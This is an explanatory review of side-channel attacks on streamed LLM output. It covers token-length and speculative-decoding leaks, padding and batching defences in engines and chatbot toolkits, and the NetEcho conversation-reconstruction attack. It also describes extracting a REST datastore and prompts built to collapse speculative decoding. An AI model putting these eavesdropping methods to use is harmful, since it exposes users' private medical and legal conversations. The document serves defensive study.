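Sun and Xiao show that exact hiding is possible in principle for shared caches on a single server, with an overhead that grows with time, but that any benefit a customer can observe is also a signal. Similarly, when streaming delivers predictable text to the user sooner, an observer sees it arrive sooner too. A provider that sends at a constant rate gives up that visible speedup but can still keep the savings in computing time.

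## Are self-hosted inference engines protected?

Self-hosted inference engines are mostly unprotected. Companies that run their own models, sometimes to keep conversations away from outside providers, usually use an engine such as vLLM or SGLang. Both engines stream one token per message by default, and neither seems to offer padding. Both also support speculative decoding, which speeds up answers but lets an observer see how predictable the text is at each step. Operators can set the engine to send tokens in larger groups, which hides some of this information and can make a busy server faster.

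### What the engines send by default

Wang's *vLLM vs SGLang for gpt-oss-120b* compares raw streams recorded from the two engines in May 2026. Both were running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. vLLM's first three tokens were "We", " need" and " to", sent in lines of 249, 252 and 250 bytes. Each line has 247 bytes besides the token, so an observer can subtract 247 to get the token lengths, which are 2, 5 and 3. SGLang's lines have different field names but reveal token lengths in the same way, and neither engine's stream contains any padding.

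Weiss and colleagues attacked this kind of traffic in 2024. The traffic also exposes the model's reasoning, which may be as revealing as the answer because it discusses what the user asked. In Wang's recording, the reasoning used up the 200-token limit before the model began to answer.

vLLM and SGLang both have an option called `--stream-interval`, which sets how many tokens to collect before sending a message. The July 2026 documentation for both engines lists the default as 1 and describes the option as a choice between smoother text and higher throughput, without mentioning privacy.

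The option can make a large difference to speed. elvischenv (2025), the developer who proposed it for vLLM, tested an interval of 10 on a server handling 1,024 requests at once:

| | Interval of 1 | Interval of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all users together | 34,079 | 53,404 |
| Median wait for the first token | 2.3 s | 0.26 s |
| Median gap between messages | 25 ms | 137 ms |

The server had spent much of its time sending messages, so sending fewer left more time to generate text. Users saw the text arrive in larger chunks but got the whole answer sooner. A lightly loaded server would probably gain much less.

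Defaults differ widely even within NVIDIA's software. One of its engines sends a message after every step unless the developer sets an interval, according to NVIDIA's *Streaming Output*. But Dynamo, its system for running models across many machines, collects 20 tokens at a time when it uses its SGLang text processor, again to improve throughput. Dynamo still sends the first piece of text immediately, as vLLM does, so an observer can see the length of the first token, which is a small leak.

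Many operators run the engine behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives users' requests and passes them on. The proxy often handles the encryption. SGLang has no certificate by default, so it sends unencrypted text unless the operator supplies one or the proxy encrypts the connection.

A proxy may also change how the text is grouped. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway with a plugin for AI traffic, forwards every piece as soon as it arrives if `streaming_flush_interval_ms` is set to 0, so an observer sees much the same pattern as without a proxy. A higher value, judging by the setting's name, makes the gateway collect pieces and send them together at regular intervals. A proxy could also pad messages, as Cloudflare's does, but an operator would probably have to write the padding code.

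### How speculative decoding reveals the text

A large model normally needs one pass through its calculations for each token, but with speculative decoding it can get several tokens out of a pass. *Exstill*, a paper about a chip for producing the guesses, describes the method in detail (*Exstill* (2026) calls the small model the draft and the large one the target). Each round works as follows:

1. The draft model proposes the next K tokens, one at a time.
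2. The large model checks all K in a single pass.
3. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects.
4. It adds one token of its own, either a replacement for the rejected proposal or, if it accepted them all, the next token.

With K = 3, a round produces between one and four tokens. Suppose a medical chatbot is writing "You should see a doctor if the blisters reach your eyes." and each word and the full stop is one token.

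| Round | Draft's proposals | Tokens produced | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You, should, see | You should see a | 4 |
| 2 | doctor, if, you | doctor if the | 3 |
| 3 | pain, gets, worse | blisters | 1 |
| 4 | spread, to, your | reach | 1 |
| 5 | your, eyes, full stop | your eyes. | 3 |

The count trace is 4, 3, 1, 1, 3. The model produces the stock phrase at the beginning quickly and slows down at the words specific to this patient. If the answer were "You should see a doctor if you have a fever.", the draft might get every word right, and the count trace would then be 4, 4, 3. An observer who has recorded both answers before can tell them apart without knowing any of the words.

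Multi-token prediction works in much the same way, but extra parts of the large model propose the later tokens, so it doesn't need a separate draft model. The technique is now common, and 20 of the 32 speculative methods that vLLM lists are forms of it, including versions for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google's Gemma family. Speculative decoding seems to be off in vLLM until the operator chooses a method.

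Operators have a good reason to turn on speculative decoding, because it generates text faster. If a round produces τ tokens on average, the speedup is about τ / (v + d), where v is the time for the checking pass and d is the wait for the draft, both measured in normal single-token steps. With τ = 4.4, v = 1.2 and d = 0.3, the speedup is about 2.9.

The number of accepted tokens can depend heavily on the prompt. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) and *Speedbumps* (2026) study prompts designed to make the large model reject draft tokens, so that the server loses its speedup. An eavesdropper can't choose the prompt but benefits from the same dependence.

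### Identifying one question out of fifty

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues measured how much this reveals in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of 50 questions, such as "What causes Shingles?" and "Who is at highest risk for Diabetes?". The observer sends each question up to 30 times, records the packet sizes, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then has to identify the question behind each of 250 new recordings. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

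The observer can't see the number of tokens directly but can estimate it, imperfectly, from the size of each packet. In the example above, " blisters" and " a fever." are both nine characters long, but the first is one token and the second is three. In one of the team's recordings, size and token count had a correlation of 0.75. That was enough for the classifier, which only needs a pattern that recurs when someone asks the same question.

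They tested four methods, which differ in where the guesses come from:

- REST looks up likely continuations in a datastore of existing text, here 120,000 chatbot conversations.
- LADE reuses short sequences of tokens that the model produced earlier.
- BiLD uses a separate small model.
- EAGLE predicts from the large model's internal calculations. The team ran it on vLLM, on a rented server more than 1,500 miles from the user.

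The table shows accuracy at three temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, so answers to the same question vary more at higher temperatures.

| Method | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 68% | 61.2% |
| BiLD | 74% | 52% | 34% |
| BiLD, symptom questions only | 95.2% | 77.6% | 63.6% |
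| EAGLE on vLLM | 77.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |

EAGLE was also tested at 0.6, with 65.6% accuracy. BiLD has two rows because the paper's headline figures for it appear to come from a second experiment, in which all 50 questions began "What are the symptoms of". The higher scores in that experiment suggest the classifier was detecting the content of the answers, not just the form of the question.

These figures assume that the observer knows the exact wording of every question, which would be realistic only for a chatbot with a fixed menu of questions. When the team trained on the original questions and tested on rephrased ones, the best results were 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. They also trained on a list of 50 common diseases written without reference to the test questions. The classifier then named a disease with similar symptoms 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for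 guessing from the same list, so the leak is real, but an observer would be wrong about most conversations.

REST can also leak parts of its datastore to a malicious user. When REST guesses several tokens correctly, they arrive together, so the user can tell that they came from the datastore. By repeatedly asking the model to continue phrases that had already leaked, Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. This would be serious if the datastore held other users' conversations. Padding doesn't help, because the user can read the decrypted messages. The team advises filling the datastore only with public text and removing personal details.

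### How well the defences worked

Padding every token to the same length stops the 2024 attack but not this one, because a message with three padded tokens is still three times as long as a message with one. With every token padded, the attack's accuracy at a temperature of 0.3 was still 40% to 50% for LADE and about 80% for BiLD. At a temperature of 1.0, it fell to about 20% and 30%. The server has to pad the whole message instead, after putting the tokens together.

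Wei and colleagues tested two ways of doing that and also tried combining the tokens from several rounds. The table gives results for the 50 mixed questions at a temperature of 0.8. The last column shows how much the text in each message grows on average, as a range because the three methods differ.

| Defence | LADE | REST | BiLD | Size of text and padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | 1× |
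| Random padding, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5× to 1.9× |
| Random padding, up to 12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% | 2× to 2.8× |
| Random padding, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48% | 5.2% | 3.1× to 4.6× |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1× to 8.2× |
| Constant length of 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | 230× |

Random padding works well for LADE and BiLD. A few bytes are enough to obscure the difference between one token and two, and with up to 48 bytes the attack is close to guessing. REST is much harder to protect because its pattern hardly changes between answers, so the classifier can still detect it through considerable noise. Constant-length padding reduces the attack to about chance on all three.

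In vLLM's format, each message has 247 bytes of wrapper around four or five bytes of text, so padding the text to 1,024 bytes makes the whole message only about five times as large. The 230-fold increase counts only the text. Random padding of up to 48 bytes adds about 10% to the whole message.

The constant length could also be much shorter. Wei and colleagues chose 1,024 bytes to allow for methods that can produce 128 tokens in a round, but an engine that drafts three tokens at a time never produces more than four per round. Padding the text to 128 bytes would leave room for four tokens of 32 characters each and make a typical message about 50% larger. That increase is unlikely to deter anyone who already accepts the bandwidth of ordinary streaming.

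Their other defence is token aggregation, in which the server collects the tokens from several rounds and sends them together. Aggregating over 20 rounds reduced the attack's accuracy to as low as 9.2% for LADE, 11.2% for BiLD and 52% for REST. For rephrased questions, it fell to 5.2%, 4% and 17.6%. Aggregation adds no bytes, but the user waits longer between updates, about half a second if a round takes 25 milliseconds. The size of each batch still varies with the text, which is probably why so much of REST's pattern survives.

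Wei and colleagues also propose packet splitting but did not test it. The server would send the tokens from each round in separate packets, spread out evenly until the next round. An observer could still count the packets in each round, so the server would also have to limit how many it sends per round and save the rest for later. This would delay the text by an amount that depends on the model and the speculative method. At the extreme, the server would send packets at a constant rate.

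### Would constant-length padding survive timing?

The 2% result applies to an observer who looks only at sizes. One who also measures timing might do better, though perhaps not by inferring how many proposed tokens the model accepts in each round. If the engine sends all the tokens from a round in one message, the time between messages is roughly the duration of a round. A round takes about as long whether the model accepts every proposal or none, so the timing reveals little about how many it accepted.

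This protection disappears if the server sends each token separately, because the tokens from one round then arrive in a burst that an observer can count. Wei and colleagues modified vLLM to do this so they could compare their attack with Carlini and Nasr's timing attack. Using only arrival times, a classifier identified the right question 14.4% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 4.8% at 1.0. In a simulation of a heavily loaded server, accuracy at 0.3 fell to 6.4%. Timing was a much weaker signal than size, but 14.4% is still seven times the chance level, and the classifier was trained on only 30 recordings of each question.

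Constant-length padding also leaves the number of messages visible. In the earlier example, the answer about blisters takes five messages and the one about fever takes three. The result of exactly 2% is therefore a little surprising, since answers to 50 medical questions would normally differ in length. Perhaps all the answers reached the same length limit, or the classifier used only a fixed number of rounds. In either case, an observer of a real service would probably do somewhat better than 2%, even if the padding completely hid the speculation pattern.

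### A stricter test of security

*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attacks the same weakness, but first defines a secure service using an indistinguishability framework, an idea from cryptography. Such definitions usually describe a game in which the attacker chooses two conversations, the service carries out one of them at random, and the attacker must identify which. If the attacker is right with probability p, the advantage is 2p − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. The service is secure if no practical attacker can get an advantage noticeably above 0.

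This standard is demanding because the attacker chooses the pair. An engine with default settings fails it because anybody can tell a one-line answer from an essay. Fixed-size padding fails for the same reason unless the definition only allows pairs of equal length. A low average accuracy over 50 medical questions can hide a few that are easy to recognise, but a game of this kind would expose them.

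The attack uses the encrypted packets to infer the size of each token and whether speculative decoding produced it. In medical and financial applications, it inferred private attributes of users with 71% to 92% accuracy on a vLLM service and 50% to 90% accuracy on ChatGPT. If the attributes inferred with 50% accuracy had only two possible values, that result would be no better than a coin toss. Accuracy on vLLM never fell that low, which fits the other evidence that self-hosted engines leak more than large commercial services.

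Soleimani and colleagues also examined defences that hide these signals to different degrees. Those that hid more used more bandwidth or delayed the text longer.

### What an operator can switch on

The easiest step is to raise `--stream-interval` to about 10, which requires no change to users' software. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulation, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models. The larger interval may also save money on a busy server.

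With speculative decoding on, however, the interval is only a minimum. The engine waits until it has at least N tokens and then sends all of them, so with K drafted tokens a message can contain up to N + K. With an interval of 5, the answer about blisters would arrive in groups of 4, 5 and 3 tokens, and the one about fever in groups of 4 and 7. An interval of 10 with three drafted tokens gives groups of 10 to 13, which hides the counts fairly well.

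But the timing then becomes more informative. Easy text can fill a group of 10 in three rounds, while hard text may need ten, so the gap between messages can be more than three times as long. Wei and colleagues' aggregation instead collects tokens over a fixed number of rounds, which keeps the timing regular but lets the sizes vary. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how well `--stream-interval` works, and nobody seems to have tested it against an observer who uses both message size and timing.

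An operator with sensitive users has several further options:

- **Turn speculative decoding off.** Every group except the first and last then has exactly N tokens, and the count trace reveals almost nothing. The price is the speedup, which Wei and colleagues put at two to five times.
- **Turn streaming off** for work that can wait.
- **Pad at the proxy.** A short program can add a filler field to each message, as Cloudflare and OpenAI do. It should pad the combined text of a message to a fixed size large enough for the biggest group.

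The padding has to be on the last encrypted connection before the user, or a later server may strip it out.

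## Does a protected API protect the chat application built on it?

A protected API usually does little for the users of a chatbot built on it. Each of the chatbot's answers crosses the network twice, first from the model provider to the chatbot's server and then from that server to the user. The provider's padding covers only the first trip, and most eavesdroppers can watch only the second.

### Two encrypted connections

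Suppose a law firm's chatbot uses GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. The lawyer's browser has an encrypted connection to the chatbot's server, and the server has a separate one to OpenAI. The server decrypts each message from OpenAI, takes out the text and discards the rest, including the filler. It then puts the text into its own format and encrypts it again for the browser.

Vercel's *Stream Protocols* documents one such format. Vercel is a web-hosting company that also maintains the AI SDK, a toolkit for building chatbots. The toolkit's server sends each piece of text in a line like this, with a long identifier that is shortened here:

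`data: {"type":"text-delta","id":"msg_686…","delta":"Hello"}`

The identifier in Vercel's example has 52 characters and stays the same throughout a block of text, so everything except the text takes up 100 bytes, including the two line breaks at the end. The table shows how four messages from the GPT-5 stream of November 2025 would look if a chatbot forwarded them in this format.

| Text | Bytes from OpenAI to the chatbot | Bytes from the chatbot to the user |
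|---|---|---|
| "J" | about 290 | 101 |
| ".R" | about 290 | 102 |
| " Tolkien" | about 290 | 108 |
| "Adventure" | about 290 | 109 |

OpenAI's padding makes all four messages the same size, but an observer on the user's side can subtract 100 from each message's size to find the length of every token. The toolkit also has a plain-text mode, which sends the words without JSON, so the observer has even less to subtract.

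OpenAI doesn't promise protection beyond the connection to its API. Its description of the padding option refers to the network links "between your application and the OpenAI API". That description appears in *StreamOptions* in LangChain, another toolkit for LLM applications.

A stranger on the café Wi-Fi, an employer or a home internet provider can record the user's connection to the chatbot. Few of them can record the connection from the chatbot's server to OpenAI, which typically runs between data centres. That connection is also a harder target because many users' conversations come from the same server, and an observer would have to work out which conversation belonged to which user. The padding therefore protects the connection where users need it less. The exception is a program that calls the API directly from the user's device, such as a desktop app in which people enter their own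 API key, because the padding covers its only connection.

Tokens grouped by the provider can stay grouped when a chatbot's server forwards them to the user, depending on how the provider groups them. GPT-4o's API put two tokens into most packets, but apparently as two separate events. A chatbot's server reads events one at a time and normally forwards each immediately, so it would send the two tokens separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put nearly 18 tokens into a single event, and a server that forwards events unchanged would keep those tokens together. A chatbot built on Gemini might therefore protect its users better than one built on GPT-4o.

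Padding would also reach the browser if the server forwarded the provider's messages without unpacking them. Pimcore's *Provider Compatibility* describes a proxy that passes each event "through unchanged". That proxy serves software on the same machine, but a chatbot's server could forward OpenAI's padded messages the same way. The page in the browser would then have to read OpenAI's format instead of the toolkit's.

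### Topic classification on six systems

Zhang and colleagues measured how much information the second connection leaks. The figures for token counts alone in the discussion of padding come from the same experiment.

The medical prompts came from DDXPlus, a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with symptoms, a medical history and a known diagnosis. The legal prompts came from LEDGAR, which contains nearly 100,000 contract provisions, labelled by type, from filings with the US securities regulator. The team collected about 10,000 traces from DeepSeek's services and about 5,000 from GPT-4o and from vLLM, which ran the open model Qwen3-32B.

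Each trace was a sequence giving the number of tokens in each group and their average length in characters. The classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Training it took about ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the queries to DeepSeek and OpenAI cost about $40 in total, so a determined individual could repeat the attack.

The table shows the share of test conversations in which the classifier's first guess was right, followed by the share in which the right topic was among its first three guesses. With ten topics in each field, random guessing would score 10% and 30%.

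| System | What the observed connection carried | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Single tokens, in bursts | 98.2% / 99.5% | 92.9% / 98.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per message | 93.7% / 98.8% | 88.7% / 98.0% |
| GPT-4o's API | Two tokens per message | 73.0% / 87.3% | 80.7% / 94.4% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | Single tokens | 92.0% / 97.3% | 89.2% / 97.6% |
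| Chatbot built on vLLM | Single tokens, in bursts | 91.6% / 98.4% | 89.6% / 95.5% |
| vLLM's API | Groups of varying size | 87.4% / 95.1% | 85.6% / 93.9% |

The two rows for GPT-4o are the most informative because the model is the same in both. An observer of the API misidentified 27% of the medical conversations, while an observer of the chatbot misidentified only 8%. For the legal conversations, the error rate fell from 19% for the API to 11% for the chatbot. Each figure comes from about 500 test conversations, so chance could move it by two to four points, too little to explain either gap. The API hid the lengths of individual tokens by sending them in pairs, but the chatbot exposed them again.

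With DeepSeek and vLLM, the chatbot was only four or five points easier to attack than the API. Their APIs were less protected to begin with, because the number of tokens in each group already revealed a good deal. For instance, Zhang and colleagues noticed that groups of three tokens from DeepSeek tended to mark the start of a new line or section, so an observer could infer part of an answer's layout.

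The gap for GPT-4o persisted in a larger test, which used 80,000 samples across 100 types of legal provision and cost about $1,000. The classifier identified the right type 92% of the time on the chatbot and 80% on the API. Some types were far more common than others, so always guessing the most common one would have scored above 1%, but the team did not report how far above.

### Missing defences and broken ones

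Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither deliberate nor incidental defences "can completely eliminate" the leak. Their results support this for grouping, since all three APIs grouped tokens and still leaked. They are much weaker evidence about padding, because none of the connections in the table were padded.

The chatbot built on vLLM comes closest. To imitate a padded provider, the team padded the traffic between the engine and the chatbot's server. The server then removed the padding, and the classifier attacked the unpadded connection to the user. (In describing the set-up, Zhang and colleagues say they added padding to both vLLM systems, but their results treat the vLLM API as having only grouping. The accuracy fits this, because it rose when the classifier could use lengths, which padding would have hidden.)

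The team also did not attack the chatbots that pad the user's connection, such as ChatGPT. McDonald and Bar Or's Azure test is better evidence that padding can fail, because they recorded a padded connection directly.

Zhang and colleagues used Next.js, a common website framework, to build the GPT-4o chatbot in the table. Its results show how much a chatbot leaks when its developer uses standard tools without considering traffic analysis. Commercial products such as Harvey and Glass Health may leak more or less, since their developers can change how the server sends text.

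Zhang and colleagues rebuilt some of their traces from the APIs' plain text, so those traces lack padding and some of the noise of a real network. The 73.0% for GPT-4o's API therefore seems to apply to an API without OpenAI's current padding.

That padding would widen the gap. If it hid every length, someone watching the API's traffic who ignored timing would do little better than guessing, while someone watching the chatbot's traffic would be right as often as before.

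### Message formats that leak more

Some services add other information to each message, and its size can also depend on the text. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases.

SiliconFlow, a company that hosts open models, includes a running count of tokens in every message:

`usage: {prompt_tokens: 123, completion_tokens: 1, total_tokens: 124}`

These numbers make the message longer but don't hide the token's length. The observer knows how many tokens the answer has so far, so they can allow for the extra digit when the count goes from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100. Zhang and colleagues found that errors would arise only briefly, after the total passes 999.

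The running total of prompt and answer tokens can also reveal the exact length of the prompt. If the prompt has 123 tokens, the total reaches 1,000 at the 877th token of the answer, and every message from then on is one byte longer because the total has gained a digit. An observer who spots the change can subtract 877 from 1,000 to get the number of tokens in the prompt. This leak is minor, since the size of the user's request already gives a rough idea of that number.

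Log-probabilities leak more. A developer can ask an API to report how likely the model thought each token was, usually for debugging. The message for " other" then contains these extra fields:

`token: other, logprob: 0.0, bytes: [32,111,116,104,101,114]`

The token now appears twice as text and once as a list of numbers, one for each byte. Most lower-case letters have a three-digit number, which takes four bytes with its comma. Each extra letter therefore makes the message about six bytes longer instead of one, so differences in token length are easier to see through random padding.

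The length of the list also leaks some information about which letters the text contains. The codes for a, b and c have two digits (97 to 99), while those for d to z have three (100 to 122). The words "face" and "dogs" both have four letters, but the list for "face" is two bytes shorter because it contains an a and a c. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about languages whose characters take up different numbers of bytes.

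The token's log probability also affects the size of the message. When the model was practically certain of a token, the value was 0.0. For " two" in their example, it was -0.004620472434908152, which is 18 characters longer. The size of the message can therefore show whether the model was nearly certain of the next word, which is roughly what speculative decoding reveals. The varying number of digits also makes the token's length harder to measure, which Zhang and colleagues' formula for the difference in size doesn't account for.

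If OpenAI also rounds these messages up to a multiple of 16 bytes, the rounding could not hide an 18-byte difference. The risk is limited because few applications need log-probabilities, and a chatbot's server has little reason to forward them to the user. Other additions are harmless, such as vLLM's `reasoning_content` field, which often stays the same from one message to the next.

### Why applications rarely pad

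To add padding to a web chatbot, a developer has to change both the server that sends the text and the page that reads it. The compatibility problems that Zhang and colleagues think deter companies from padding have also occurred in practice.

Most of the examples concern requests. OpenAI's padding switch is one of the `stream_options` settings, which other companies' servers have not always accepted. *Errors with some providers that don't ignore extra parameters*, a bug report from the wiki software maker XWiki, says that requests to Fireworks and Mistral failed partly because of `stream_options`. OpenAI introduced these settings to report token counts, which also caused trouble for providers that imitate its API, according to Vercel's *NaN token counts when using streamText with OpenAI models*. Vercel then left the settings off unless the developer asked for them.

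The padding switch has the same problem. async-openai, a library for Rust programs, leaves `include_obfuscation` out of a request unless the developer sets it. According to a comment in its code, some OpenAI-compatible providers, such as NVIDIA NIM, reject unrecognized fields. A toolkit therefore cannot safely request padding from every provider.

None of this prevents a provider from padding by default, as OpenAI and Cloudflare do, because the customer doesn't have to request anything.

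The compatibility argument is weaker still for the connection to the user. The same developer usually controls both the server and the page, so nobody else's software has to handle the new field. The main obstacle is the toolkit. Developers who rely on Vercel's format would have to change code they can normally leave alone, and Vercel would have to consider people who have written their own compatible servers in other languages.

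### What toolkits offered in 2026

Vercel's AI SDK had reached version 7 by 2026, according to its documentation. The SDK's format has about 25 kinds of event, for text, reasoning, files, errors and tool use, but none for padding. Developers can define their own events and could use one to carry filler. The server would have to send the filler in the same encrypted message as the text, because an observer could ignore filler sent separately.

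Vercel's *smoothStream* describes an option in the toolkit that collects text on its way to the user and releases it in pieces, by default one word at a time with a 10-millisecond delay between words. Vercel's stated aim is a "more natural reading experience".

The option's default setting can reduce privacy. If the provider sends five words in one event, the option sends each word separately. The observer can then see the word lengths that the provider's grouping had hidden, and can count the words in each group because they leave in a quick burst.

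Some developers want this. TanStack, an open-source project with its own AI toolkit, received a request to copy the feature with a tool that takes the provider's groups and sends them on word by word, because grouped text made for a "chunky, jarring" experience. Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, and ocaml-ai-sdk's *Module Ai_core.Smooth_stream*, a version for the OCaml programming language, offer the same options as Vercel. Their listed options control delays and the size of the pieces, and do not include padding.

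Other settings reveal much less. The table shows the text lengths an observer would see for "You should see a doctor if the blisters reach your eyes."

| How the server divides the text | Lengths in characters |
|---|---|
| Word by word (Vercel's default when smoothing is on) | 4, 7, 4, 2, 7, 3, 4, 9, 6, 5, 5 |
| Five characters at a time | 5 eleven times, then 1 |
| Twenty characters at a time | 20, 20, 16 |
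| Line by line | 56 |

Sending whole words is slightly safer than sending single tokens. Punctuation stays attached to the word before it, so the observer can no longer find the ends of sentences by looking for tokens of length one, as the 2024 attack did. Rare words that the model splits into several tokens also arrive whole. But most common English words are a single token, so the sequence of word lengths is nearly the same as the sequence of token lengths.

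Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has tried two other methods in its chatbot's code. With one, *Group tokens randomly*, the server had a 33% chance of sending the waiting text after each new token, and always sent it once it exceeded 30 characters. Groups averaged about three tokens, and the same answer would be divided differently each time, but about a third of the messages still contained a single token.

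Hugging Face's *Send characters by groups of 5* replaced this with pieces of exactly five characters around the spring of 2024. This was soon after the token-length attack became public, though Hugging Face gave no reason in the change itself. Pieces of equal length hide token lengths without any filler. The server still sent at most one piece for each new token, and none if fewer than five characters were waiting, so a run of short tokens would cause a pause. The number of pieces also revealed the length of the whole answer.

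Some tools for chat platforms send text in much larger groups to reduce the number of messages. Slack's *ChatStreamerOptions* sets a default of 256 characters, or about 57 tokens, to help developers stay within Slack's rate limits. Slack then sends the text to the user over a third connection, but it can't forward words it hasn't received, so the grouping should mostly remain.

Stream, which sells software for adding chat to apps, sends every update to everyone who has the conversation open. In a group chat, an eavesdropper near any one participant could therefore record the chatbot's answer.

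A chat application can smooth text in the browser without undoing the provider's grouping. Upstash, a database company, describes a chat page that does this, and Hugging Face has code that recombines tokens after they reach the browser. TanStack lets developers write a rule for when to emit new text, as documented in its *ChunkStrategy*. A rule that waits for larger groups would reduce the leak only if it runs on the server.

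Vercel's option could provide a fairly good defence with different settings. It accepts a custom function for dividing the text, and a short one could release text exactly 20 characters at a time. With the delay set to 100 milliseconds, the server would send at most 200 characters a second. The fastest open model that Pouryousef and colleagues measured produces about 240 a second, so text would queue and the messages would leave at a steady pace. A 400-token answer would take about nine seconds instead of eight.

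The observer could still see the length of the answer. Messages with quotation marks or line breaks would be slightly longer because JSON adds backslashes to them, and a slower model would leave gaps whenever the queue ran empty. Nobody seems to have tested such a setting against a classifier, but it would need only a few lines of code on the server and no change to the page.

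## How much would a real eavesdropper learn?

A real eavesdropper would probably learn less than the two most alarming results suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that NetEcho recovers 95% of conversations, including the user's prompt. McDonald and Bar Or report that an observer could find one sensitive conversation among 10,000 with no false alarms. But NetEcho's figure depends on a lenient definition of success, and McDonald and Bar Or tested too few conversations to support their claim about false alarms. Both attacks still expose leaks, especially on connections without padding.

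### How NetEcho rebuilds a conversation

The attacker needs access to the same application as the victim. Zhang and colleagues imagine a coworker who has an account on the same chatbot and records other people's traffic on a shared network. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the application thousands of prompts and stores each prompt and answer with the traffic they caused.
2. After recording the victim's traffic, the attacker searches the store for the conversations with the most similar traffic.
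3. A language model on the attacker's own computer writes an answer, using those conversations as examples. The program rejects text that doesn't fit the recorded lengths.
4. A reasoning model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, adds the results to the store and searches again.

The search uses two neural networks. One turns a traffic recording into a list of numbers, and the other does the same with a text. Training brings the two lists close together when the recording and the text belong to the same conversation, so the search can match a new recording to texts similar in meaning to the conversation it captured. This works for about 80% of recordings.

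The reasoning model guesses the prompt from the retrieved prompts, which it receives in order from the weakest match to the strongest. Suppose they describe a cough, then a cough with fever, then a cough with fever and chest pain. The model can infer that the victim's prompt probably goes further in the same direction, and it writes three versions to try. Zhang and colleagues ran up to three rounds of this, using fewer than 700 extra queries per system attacked.

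The 2024 attack gave an eavesdropper no way to check a guess, a problem that NetEcho partly solves. If the search has picked the wrong topic, the local model has to use unsuitable words to match the recorded lengths, and it gives the resulting text a noticeably lower probability. When the probability is low, the attack tries the next most likely topics. This probably catches a wrong guess about a disease more often than a wrong guess about a symptom.

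The attack is cheap, at about $55 in API fees. Probing DeepSeek and OpenAI cost about $40, and guessing the prompts cost about $15. Rebuilding 1,200 conversations also took around 150 hours of GPU time, or about seven and a half minutes per conversation.

### What counts as a recovered conversation

Zhang and colleagues score each reconstruction in three ways. Edit similarity compares two texts character by character, ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and cosine similarity compares their meaning. An attack succeeds if the similarity, averaged over the prompt and the answer, reaches 50%.

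The table gives the average of the three scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The top row covers the stored conversations that the search retrieved, before the language models wrote anything.

| System | Medical answers | Medical prompts | Legal answers | Legal prompts | Success rate, medical / legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved conversations | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.42 | – |
| DeepSeek chatbot | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 100% / 100% |
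| DeepSeek API | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 93% / 90% |
| GPT-4o API | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 96% / 94% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 100% / 100% |
| vLLM chatbot | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 97% / 100% |
| vLLM API | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 79% / 95% |

Averaged over prompts and answers, the retrieved conversations already score 0.69 on the medical data and 0.52 on the legal data. A typical conversation therefore passes the 50% test before the attack has written a word. On vLLM's API, the finished medical reconstructions also average 0.69, no better than the starting material, yet 79% of them count as successes. (The paper gives one starting score for all six systems, so vLLM's own may have been slightly different.)

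According to the paper's abstract, NetEcho recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation. That figure is an average of these similarity scores, and the starting material averages 60%.

The gains differ greatly between types of text. Legal answers improve most, from 0.63 to an average of 0.83, and those from the vLLM chatbot nearly match the original word for word. Medical prompts barely improve, from 0.80 to 0.83. These prompts are questionnaires with a fixed layout, so any two share most of their text. Legal prompts improve substantially, from 0.42 to 0.53, but much of their wording is still wrong.

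Comparing the results with the retrieved conversations slightly understates what the attack learns from the victim's traffic, because the search has already used that traffic. A random conversation from the same application would be a better baseline, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They did give the victim's prompt to the attacker's local model, without any traffic, and its answers scored 0.55 on medical data and 0.62 on legal data when compared with the real ones. NetEcho scored higher on all six systems without knowing the prompt, though only slightly higher on some. The traffic therefore reveals wording that even the prompt would not.

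The two GPT-4o rows also show that batching tokens in pairs removed most of what the lengths had added to the reconstruction. On the chatbot, which sent single tokens, the attack improved on the retrieved answers by 30 points for medical data and 24 for legal data. On the API, which sent tokens in pairs, the gains were 7 points and 1 point respectively. The success rates barely reflect this difference, since they fell only from 100% to 96% and 94%.

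None of this traffic had padding, so NetEcho's 95% is no evidence that an eavesdropper can rebuild a padded conversation.

### Private details

An attack can earn a high similarity score and still get the private details wrong. Two medical questionnaires that differ only in the patient's age and symptoms can score above 0.9 for similarity in meaning. Names, dates and amounts of money are particularly hard to guess, because a language model assigns similar probabilities to alternatives of the same length.

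Passwords are an extreme case, which McDonald and Bar Or discussed on a Microsoft podcast in December 2025 because programmers often give chatbots code that contains one. McDonald expected the 2024 attack to have great difficulty reconstructing a password, but thought token lengths might narrow a billion possible passwords to about a hundred.

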